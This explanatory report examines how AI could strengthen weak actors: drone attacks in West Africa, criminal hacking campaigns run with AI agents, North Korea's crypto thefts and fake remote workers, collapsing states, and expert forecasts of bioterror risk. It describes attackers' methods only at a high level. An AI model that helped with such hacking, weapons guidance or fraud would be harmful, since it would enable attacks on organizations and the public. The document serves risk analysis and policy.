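The cost ratio is worse for defenders when the attacker is an insurgent group. If the group's drone costs $500, even a $1,400 Sting interceptor costs almost three times as much. Firing one to save an aircraft would still be worthwhile, but a poor army would have to buy interceptors, radar and training for every base that insurgents might attack.

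West African armies have mostly had no such defenses. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone weapons in only 10 of the 245 incidents. In their simulation, a combined system of sensors, jammers and interceptors cut expected losses by 48 to 89 percent, depending on the kind of site. It stopped about 90 percent of standard drones but only 51 percent of a newer type that resists jamming. It also kept only about six interceptors ready, far too few for the 25 drones at Gao. Smoke grenades, which hide soldiers from a drone's camera, cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 percent at a small fraction of the cost. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Lyammouri and Milnes say the largest uncertainty is how often a given site will be attacked.

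### One hacker, many victims

Criminal hackers could cause serious disruption before they had AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In 2021 the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, briefly disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast and collected a ransom. AI agents have reduced the number of people needed to attack many organizations at once.

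In August 2025, Anthropic reported an early case of AI-assisted hacking. Criminals had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of its cases.

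| Attacker | Organizations attacked | What AI did | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached | Scouted targets, wrote tools and checked findings | 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including party donor records |
| An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | A software company and about 200 of its customers | Nearly all the work | Customer data, and login tokens for more than 40 organizations |
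| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Scouted and attacked targets in parallel | Access keys from an AI vendor, but not the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Searched for software flaws around the clock | Student data and citizens' records |

The activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the activist also built a site where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of records from older leaks. The site could expose a great many people to harassment, but that harm is hard to measure in money.

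Most of the known losses in these cases are also stolen data. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and tried to extort it by posting the material online. The Russian-speaking criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data from an earlier victim. That demand does not show how much the victim lost, and the report does not total what victims paid or spent on repairs.

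The hackers managed with Anthropic's less capable models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, which are more capable and have stronger safeguards. The hackers used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and flaws that the victims had not fixed, but worked faster than before. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

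Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. The company also says these were its most notable cases, not typical ones. Its investigators found them among its own users, so the report does not show how many attackers run open-weight models on their own machines.

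Authorities, security researchers and the press reported other cases in the fall of 2026. Switzerland confirmed its first five cases of cyberattacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate may be lower than 80 percent, because victims may never notice many failed attempts.

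Google's researchers confirmed that an AI system had built and run an attack that stole thousands of logins in under six hours with barely any human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). One hacker in Taiwan used AI agents to take emergency dispatch records from Taipei and data from organizations in three countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). One Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly breached more than 100 company websites, at a cost of $50 according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026).

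Lower costs make more targets worth attacking. Suppose a break-in takes $4,000 of skilled labor, and one victim in 50 pays a ransom of $100,000. Ransoms then bring in an average of $2,000 per attack, which is less than the labor costs, so a rational criminal would not attempt it. If AI cuts the labor to $200, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,800. Criminals may then target a small clinic or town council that was never worth a professional's time, even though AI has not made any single attack more damaging.

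### Counting AI-assisted attacks

The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI did some of the attack work itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

The rise from 16 percent of cases in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026 is more informative than the rise in the total, which could partly reflect growing press interest. But press interest may also inflate the percentages, if journalists and security firms are more likely to write about an attack that AI ran. The tracker lists AI's involvement as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, and only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. It also includes fraud with faked voices and video, which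 is not usually called hacking.

### Many small attacks or one catastrophe

Fishman argues that people debating AI focus too much on catastrophic weapons and too little on small, targeted attacks. Terrorists often want a political effect more than a high death toll, and they can achieve it by attacking the right person or place. AI-guided weapons would let them do this from a distance, without recruiting someone willing to die. Fishman thinks turning unskilled people into competent attackers could change security as much as making the best attackers better.

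The hacking record supports this argument fairly well. One activist using AI chose 42 political targets and broke into a third of them. Drone attacks support it less directly, because West African groups carried out hundreds of them with little or no known AI. Fishman, who expects autonomous drones soon, notes that terrorists have been slow to adopt technology before. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda used social media so little, and three years later the group was using it in earnest.

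None of this shows that catastrophe is unlikely, and Fishman himself regards biological weapons as a greater risk that deserves continued work.

People responding to warnings about many small attacks usually say that defenders have the same tools. In *Tipping the Scales*, published by the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) concluded that AI had on balance helped computer defenders so far, by letting them watch more systems and respond faster. Withers added that this might not last, because the best AI may cost too much to run across everything a defender owns, attackers may automate whole operations, and attackers can tolerate errors that a defender cannot.

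GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. If a thorough check of one system cost that much, a company with 10,000 systems would pay $1.68 million to check them all once, while an attacker could try ten of them for $1,680. But many of those systems run the same software, so one discovery can protect thousands of machines. The price of a given level of AI also falls quickly. Cost is therefore a bigger obstacle for organizations with many unusual systems than for those that use standard products and update them promptly.

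Whole operations have become easier to automate since Withers wrote. Russian hackers, whom Anthropic links to a known state espionage group, had AI agents test their malicious software against security products and rebuild it whenever a product detected it. Detection used to give defenders time, because the attackers had to make new tools by hand. Anthropic says small groups now use similar methods.

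Defenders can still stop such attacks. The AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent trying to steal its cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained credentials from two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). All three could have bought AI to defend themselves, so access to defensive tools does not by itself explain why only one was safe.

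## Small and failing states

Even a poor state has advantages over hackers and insurgents, because it controls the police and does not have to hide from them. Aum Shinrikyo took its weapons facilities apart when it expected a raid, but a government can keep a laboratory or a hacking school open for decades. It can also collect taxes, import equipment legally and send people abroad on official business.

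Having time helps most with building skills. North Korea reportedly picks students who are good at mathematics and science and trains them in cyberwarfare for three to five years (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). The best then go on to elite universities. Few armed groups can plan that far ahead.

States also have diplomatic cover. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team sent advance notice to 35 countries. It can ask them to act but cannot make them.

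But a state cannot hide after an attack. Its enemies know where to find its capital, its ports and usually its leaders.

### North Korea's hackers and remote workers

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They took most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing such funds, estimates that North Korea has stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026.

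Lee equates the Binance theft with 22 percent of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025. An analyst cited in CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea* (2026) puts it at about a sixth of annual national income. These figures imply an economy of roughly $29 billion and $38 billion, respectively. Outsiders have to estimate the economy's size because North Korea publishes few economic statistics.

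It is unclear how much AI contributed to the theft. Security experts suspect that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Nobody has confirmed this, and the group's known methods include fake job interviews and meetings in person. The laundering was very fast, with about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 digital wallets, but Tom Robinson of the tracing firm Elliptic thinks it was probably done by ordinary automation with human oversight, not by an AI agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

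The average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026, according to the firm Chainalysis. A single theft could explain most of the rise, since Binance accounts for about 86 percent of the money in TRM Labs' total for 2026. The increase therefore may not be a sign of AI use.

There is better evidence that North Korea uses AI in its other online business, in which its citizens use false identities to get remote computing jobs at foreign companies. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes workers who use language models to write résumés and answer technical questions during live interviews. Since the third quarter of 2025, more of them have also used AI to change their faces and voices. One worker interviewed with an AI company and heard from about 20 others the same day. With this help,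 one person can hold several jobs at once. Some workers also steal their employers' technology, and some have sought AI jobs where they could learn skills to take home.

Investigators have traced much smaller sums to these jobs. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). That month prosecutors charged 14 people and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). These are individual cases, and the whole program earns far more. The workers live in China and about 40 other countries, and *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) names only Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina as having taken meaningful steps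 against them.

### How theft pays for weapons

Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly called stolen cryptocurrency a major source of money for North Korea's weapons. The country uses foreign currency to buy things it cannot make and, as 38 North points out about the remote workers' earnings, to pay for ports and other infrastructure. Stolen money spent on a port can still do harm, because it lets the government spend more of its own budget on missiles.

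The regime does not keep everything it steals. Companies and other operators that control some of the stolen currencies froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. But Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, the launderers bear much of the loss from a freeze. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics expects that North Korea could keep billions even if investigators recover half the money.

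If AI was responsible for a tenth of the $7.4 billion stolen in 2026, and half of that tenth paid for weapons, AI would have added $370 million to the weapons budget, or about 1.3 percent of the country's economic output on Lee's figure. Both fractions are guesses, but a chatbot that only writes convincing emails could help fund a nuclear arsenal in this way. Tests of whether a model can help design a weapon would miss this contribution.

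Stopping the thefts would not end the weapons program. North Korea has also earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, more than all the cryptocurrency in TRM Labs' count.

### Military AI and its limits

At its most recent congress, North Korea's ruling party emphasized AI in the armed forces for the first time. Khang Vu's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) reports that the plan covers every service, including the one that operates nuclear missiles. 38 North reports experiments with autonomous systems and attack drones, some at an early stage.

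Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, doubts that North Korea can carry out the plan. Despite some smuggling, export controls keep it from buying enough advanced chips for large-scale training. In 2024 it generated 4.2 percent as much electricity as South Korea. Its best source of combat data is probably Russia, which may not share much. Data from Ukraine may also be a poor match for a war in Korea, because they come mostly from a land war with trenches and plenty of room to retreat, while Seoul is only 50 kilometers from the border. The navy, air force and nuclear forces would have to train their systems on simulations.

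The Korea Economic Institute's older study, *Will Artificial Intelligence Hone North Korea's Cyber "All-Purpose Sword"?*, is less reassuring about hacking. It found no evidence that cost, electricity or access to data would stop North Korea from developing AI for hacking, though it considered skilled people and computing power more serious constraints.

Both assessments could be right, because training a large model takes far more resources than running one. Running the open-weight Kimi K3 requires 44 gaming graphics cards, which at about 600 watts each would draw some 26 kilowatts, as much as a dozen electric kettles. The cards would cost about $110,000, less than 0.002 percent of what the hackers took from Binance. Shortages of chips and electricity therefore limit North Korea's ability to build its own military AI much more than its ability to use other people's models for hacking and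 fraud.

Data are a harder problem for weapons. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study for the US Defense Department, points out that good data on weapons of mass destruction are often secret, scarce or impossible to get. The main obstacle to nuclear weapons is still the bomb material, which AI cannot produce. North Korea already has that material, but most small states do not.

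### What deters a weak state

Before nuclear weapons, a country as poor as North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak regime can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome, and dictators care about staying in power more than almost anything else.

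The same arsenal makes it hard to punish North Korea for lesser offenses. When a reporter asked President Trump about the Binance theft, he said that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to them about it." Bombing a nuclear-armed country over stolen cryptocurrency would be reckless, and North Korea is already under heavy sanctions. Farrar adds that the stolen money, along with support from Russia and China, gives Kim Jong Un less reason to bargain over his nuclear program.

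Mass killing is different because the response could end the regime. Fearon is slightly less worried about states using chemical, biological or radiological weapons than about individuals and groups doing so. States can deter one another, and a government that released a disease would have to keep its own people from catching it. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. A state might hope to escape blame by giving a weapon to a group it could deny backing, but its survival would then depend on keeping the secret.

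A state's aims matter too. Bajema and Zarka suggest that authoritarian governments may be more interested in using AI for repression at home or covert operations abroad than for building arsenals.

### The Houthis

The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, are an example of a group that has acquired a state's resources. They seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and came to govern most of the northwest, where about two-thirds of Yemenis live. They collect taxes and customs duties, run ministries and hold a major port. Iran supplies weapons and training. Since hardly any government recognizes them, they have few diplomatic relationships to lose.

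In November 2023 the Houthis in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with missiles and drones. Trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024 as shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. The Houthis' coastline beside a busy shipping route and their steady supply of Iranian weapons contributed much to this, but there is little public evidence that AI did.

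AI could make a movement like the Houthis less dependent on foreign engineers. A cell working in northern Yemen used Claude to write rocket guidance software. The Houthis control most of that region, but this does not prove that they ran the cell. A group hiding in a European city could get the same advice from a chatbot but, unlike the cell, would have nowhere to test a rocket.

The Houthis hold known territory, which exposed them to punishment, but in the summer of 2025 punishment seems to have affected whom they attacked more than whether they attacked. The United States bombed them for about seven weeks that spring, until Oman brokered a truce under which they agreed to stop attacking American ships. In July they sank two cargo ships owned by non-American companies. In August an Israeli air strike killed their prime minister and several other ministers, and they went on firing at Israel.

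### When a state fails

A collapsing government gradually loses the advantages that make states more capable than non-state groups. Tax revenue runs out, suppliers stop delivering, and specialists leave. Its leaders may also have less to fear from retaliation, because they expect to lose everything anyway.

The most familiar danger is that armed groups use these states as refuges. Afghanistan's Taliban government let al-Qaeda run training camps there before September 11, 2001. AI adds little to the value of a refuge, except that a group with a safe place to experiment can make better use of its advice.

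A failing state may also lose control of weapons, laboratories and people. After Libya's government fell in 2011, looted weapons spread to Mali and other countries. In 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, including its university laboratories, and recruited people with scientific training. The group made chemical weapons and used them in Iraq and Syria, though its guns and bombs killed far more people. Advice from AI might have let fewer specialists do more with the captured equipment.

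Outsiders have handled this danger well before. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many of its weapons. The United States, Europe, Japan and Russia also set up a center that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Open-weight models weaken that remedy a little, because they can still give advice after the scientists have left weapons work, though they cannot do the scientists' laboratory work.

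### A collapse, step by step

The remaining danger is that part of the regime attacks out of desperation. For example, a government might have lost most of its country in a civil war, while one of its security chiefs still holds one city with an airfield, a public health laboratory and a dozen trained people. His staff have an open-weight model on a few computers and some commercial drones. Foreign powers are backing his enemies, and he decides to threaten a neighboring capital with a weapon of mass destruction to make them stop.

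| Step | What AI changes | What still blocks success | Where outsiders could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to try | May make the plan look easier than it is | Fear of retaliation; officers who would rather escape | Offer exile to those who refuse, and warn those who do not |
| Gathering know-how | Fills gaps between the specialists' fields | Wrong answers; specialists who flee | Help specialists leave and find them work |
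| Getting materials | Suggests suppliers and substitutes | Shortage of cash; border controls; wary sellers | Inspect cargo; remove dangerous stocks early |
| Making the weapon | Helps with troubleshooting | Tacit knowledge, accidents, power cuts | Watch the few suitable sites, and seize them if necessary |
| Delivering it | Helps with planning and steering | A weapon that may not work on arrival | Air defenses, warnings and medical care |
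| Making the threat believable | Produces fake evidence and spreads panic | Experts who ask for proof | Check the claim quickly and publish the result |

AI helps most with know-how and with making threats. Bajema and Zarka also expect it to affect biological weapons most in early research, and they warn that false reports could magnify the panic from even a small attack. The security chief might therefore do better with a bluff than with a weapon. A bluff could still start a war if the neighbor believed it and struck first.

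He also has little time. Suppose trained people would normally need 24 months for such a project, 8 for research and planning and 16 for buying, building and testing. If AI cut research and planning to one month, the project would still take 17 months, and his city may fall in six. He could finish in time only if he had inherited a stockpile or a nearly complete program. It is therefore more urgent for outsiders to find and secure existing stocks before a government falls than to keep its officials away from chatbots.

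A failing state that already has nuclear weapons could skip most of these steps. Vu describes how an unreliable AI system might then cause a war that nobody intended. North Korea's strategy includes authorizing field commanders in advance to launch, so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. If it also let an AI system retaliate after losing contact with them, the system might mistake a temporary communications failure for an attack. Vu does not report that any such system exists. During a collapse, communications failures would be common, and poor training data would make such a mistake more likely.

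### Replacing experts or multiplying them

Some people expect small states to gain the most from AI because it can replace the experts they lack, while others expect them to gain the least because they don't have the people and industry to use it. Which view is right depends largely on whether AI replaces experts or makes existing ones more productive.

Suppose one state has 1,000 weapons engineers and another has 10. If AI doubles each engineer's output, the large state gains the equivalent of 1,000 engineers and the small state gains 10, so the gap widens. If AI instead does the work of 100 engineers for anyone who runs it, the large state's capacity grows by a tenth and the small state's grows elevenfold.

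The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study mostly took the first view about weapons of mass destruction. They thought states with skilled staff, money and secret data would gain the most. Less capable states would get help with basic information but still lack equipment, supplies and hands-on skill. Many thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably not ready to act on the answers. The study collected opinions rather than measurements, and it dates from September 2025, before the newest models. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to play a larger role if it becomes able to control robots that do the physical work.

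For hacking, the second view has more support. One activist with AI broke into at least 14 organizations, which would once have taken a team. A small state could hire a few such people and give them legal protection, and it would not need a weapons industry.

North Korea is very poor, but in 2020 South Korea's defense ministry counted 6,800 trained specialists in North Korea's cyber forces, according to the Korea Economic Institute. AI can help these specialists do more, though North Korean hackers were already stealing billions of dollars before there was good evidence that they used it. A state with the same income that had not trained such specialists would probably gain much less from AI, at least until AI agents can plan and run hacking operations with almost no skilled supervision.

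## Expert forecasts and surveys

Researchers have asked biologists, security specialists and experienced forecasters to guess, as a percentage, how likely a weak actor is to kill many thousands of people in one attack. No such attack has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its yearly chance from past cases. Experiments can't determine it either, because a trial can measure whether AI helps a novice grow cells, but not how many people would want to start an epidemic or how many of them the police would stop. Governments and AI developers still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and every such decision implies a guess about the danger.

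### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

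The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent. The institute then asked for new estimates assuming various levels of AI ability. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers. At a constant 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3 percent, and at 1.5 percent a year it is about 14 percent.

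The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if frontier models were closed, AI companies made their safeguards much harder to bypass, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgment, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. But open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the same safeguards would probably achieve less today.

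Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second listed ability, answering long written questions about biological threats.

### How well the forecasters did

When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the same institute, after o3 had matched the virologists, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, not the 1.5 percent that the earlier experts had estimated if an AI did so. The new survey asked a different group and used a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, people seem to worry less about a high test score once an AI has achieved it. The definition also covers laboratory accidents, so only part of the 0.3 percent concerns attacks.

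Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The table compares the median predictions with the share of novices who completed the three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

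The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, although with groups this small the ranking could be partly luck. Their main mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Someone who knew about only one of these errors would think the experts were either complacent or alarmist.

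Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell slightly, to 0.2 percent. They evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. Even if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 percent, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at only 0.7 percent.

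The median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These figures may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the errors that had misled participants.

### Finding the assumptions behind a number

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from separate parts because a single percentage does not show why two people disagree. The method is a fuller version of the formula that multiplies the number of able people by their chances of trying and succeeding. The estimate covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by attackers working alone or in groups of up to five.

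Righetti put the current risk at 0.15 percent a year. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and helped them make satisfactory plans for an attack. Without new safeguards, the risk would rise to about 1 percent a year. The number of people able to make a virus would grow elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk would grow only sevenfold, largely because he assumed that the newcomers would be less likely to try.

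Multiplying Righetti's central figures for each group gives that group's share of the risk. Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience account for roughly 70 percent of the risk today, though they are only about 150,000 of the 220 million people in the model. In the AI scenario, everyone else accounts for about four-fifths. Part of that shift comes from his assumption that people without such a PhD would be twice as willing to try once they knew that AI could help. Without that assumption, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 40 percent lower. Someone who doubts the 1 percent figure can therefore identify the part they doubt, and researchers can look for evidence on it.

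Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1 percent today and 0.6 percent with AI. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks, because they had read a draft containing his numbers before giving their own. They also disagreed with one another, and for some parts of the model, some reviewers' ranges of plausible values did not overlap. Righetti's own range for the AI scenario ran from 0.15 to 13 percent a year.

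### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues give no such probability in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews published evidence and does not recommend policies. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

On hacking, they find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but they are unsure whether it has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Recorded attacks could also have increased because defenders got better at detecting them. They are also uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. That depends partly on future choices about access to models, research funding and standards. For example, the lack of a standard way to check the quality of AI security tools discourages power companies from installing them,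 while criminals can use whatever seems to work.

Experts judge that AI can give detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, but that nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting equipment and materials, and of doing the physical work, still protects the public. They also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables novices. Better evidence is hard to get because some experiments could violate weapons treaties and much of the relevant information is secret.

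Specialized biological AI tools are a concern as well as chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that 23 percent of the best such tools had high potential for misuse, and that more than three-fifths of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. These tools can be powerful in narrow tasks, and chat interfaces are making them easier for untrained people to use, though it is unclear how much this helps a novice.

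The report's evidence predates December 2025, and some of its findings on hacking are already out of date. At that time, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish, and models tended to get off track in long operations. In 2026, Google confirmed an attack that AI ran with barely any human involvement, and OpenAI's models took over the hardest simulated network at Britain's AI Security Institute. The report's uncertainty about the overall balance between attackers and defenders is less outdated, because defenders can use the new models too.

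### The Rees–Pinker bet

The astronomer Martin Rees bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400 to charity.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), an article the two wrote together, sets out their reasons. Rees argued that biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment with many legitimate uses, that no government can enforce rules on it worldwide, and that a single success could be disastrous. His nightmare was a deranged loner with expertise who thought there were too many people on the planet. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a disease. He also thought that any specific kind of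 disaster that had never happened before was unlikely.

COVID-19 caused more than a million casualties well within the time limit. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker would win if it had spread naturally from animals. Most experts favored an animal origin when the bet fell due in January 2021, but the two men agreed that the evidence was not good enough and postponed the decision.

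Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that he and Rees had not set rigorous criteria for their bet because neither had expected the cause to be so unclear. They eventually agreed to settle it using *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Fewer than two had, so Pinker won.

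The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus came from the laboratory, objected that this rule tested whether officials would speak up, not where the virus came from. Most of the 11 agencies on the list had taken no position, and China's was unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory. Pinker expected to win the bet, although he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent, and a leak would mean he should have lost.

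By contrast, the 54 superforecasters in Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024) together gave a natural origin a 74 percent chance and a research accident 25 percent. After ten weeks of discussion they still disagreed, and ten of them thought an accident the most likely cause. They disagreed most about whether Chinese officials had behaved as if they were covering up an accident or as an authoritarian government would in any crisis. According to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the argument over the origin intensified again in July 2026 after the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief.

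The bet provides little evidence about weak actors, whoever deserved to win. A leak from Wuhan would have been an accident at a large, well-equipped institute, not a deliberate act by Rees's deranged loner. A single result is also a poor test of a probability, because Pinker could easily have won even if the true risk had been 1 percent a year.

### Small probabilities and the choice of experts

The newer forecasts are also hard to test. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing none in fifty years is 86 percent. If the risk is five times as high, the chance is still 47 percent, so fifty years without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate was right.

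People's answers differ widely, as one would expect with so little feedback. The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, so the median of 0.3 percent does not represent a consensus. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, though this may be partly because they copied each other.

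Vague questions also make forecasts harder to judge. Righetti recalls a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. No mass killing with such weapons followed, but insurgents in Iraq added a toxic chemical to truck bombs in 2007. Whether the experts were too pessimistic depends on whether those bombs count as a chemical attack.

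Researchers can score forecasters on questions that have early answers, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial. The 15 people who predicted it best put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 percent, and at 0.10 percent once they knew the result. But ten of the 15 were superforecasters. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters had already tended to give lower figures than specialists for most biological catastrophes in a 2022 tournament. Skill at predicting a two-month trial may also not carry over to predicting a rare attack.

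The choice of experts can change the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts from leading biology laboratories, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Some of them probably chose this work because they were already worried. Many would also know more about how to make a virus than about who would want to release one, and the estimate depends just as much on the second question.

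Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than the risk estimates themselves. If an expert's estimates are all ten times too high, this does not affect the estimated share of the risk that a safeguard would remove. But that share will be wrong if the expert misjudges the safeguard itself, for instance by overlooking attackers who use open-weight models.

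## Keeping dangerous AI abilities from attackers

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey expected three measures together to remove about 90% of the biological risk that AI had added. Two of them, closed models and stronger safeguards, limit who can use a dangerous AI ability. Developers can also check customers' identities, delay a release, leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, and guard its weights against theft. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips.

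These measures hinder some attackers far more than others. The table gives a rough judgment of each one, assuming anyone can still download a capable open-weight model.

| Measure | Lone novice | Organized group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on hosted models | Stop some, slow most | Slow it down | Little effect |
| Identity checks | Discourage anyone who fears arrest | Weak, because members can borrow or buy accounts | Weak, because agents can use false identities |
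| Delayed release | Works until a rival model appears | Works until a rival model appears | May already have a substitute |
| Filtered training data | Some effect on difficult attacks | Small effect | Can try to add the material back |
| Security against theft | Helps only by preventing leaks | Mostly helps by preventing leaks | Blocks a likely thief |
| Chip export controls | May slow the next open-weight model | May slow the next open-weight model | Hinder training more than use |

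### Safeguards and identity checks

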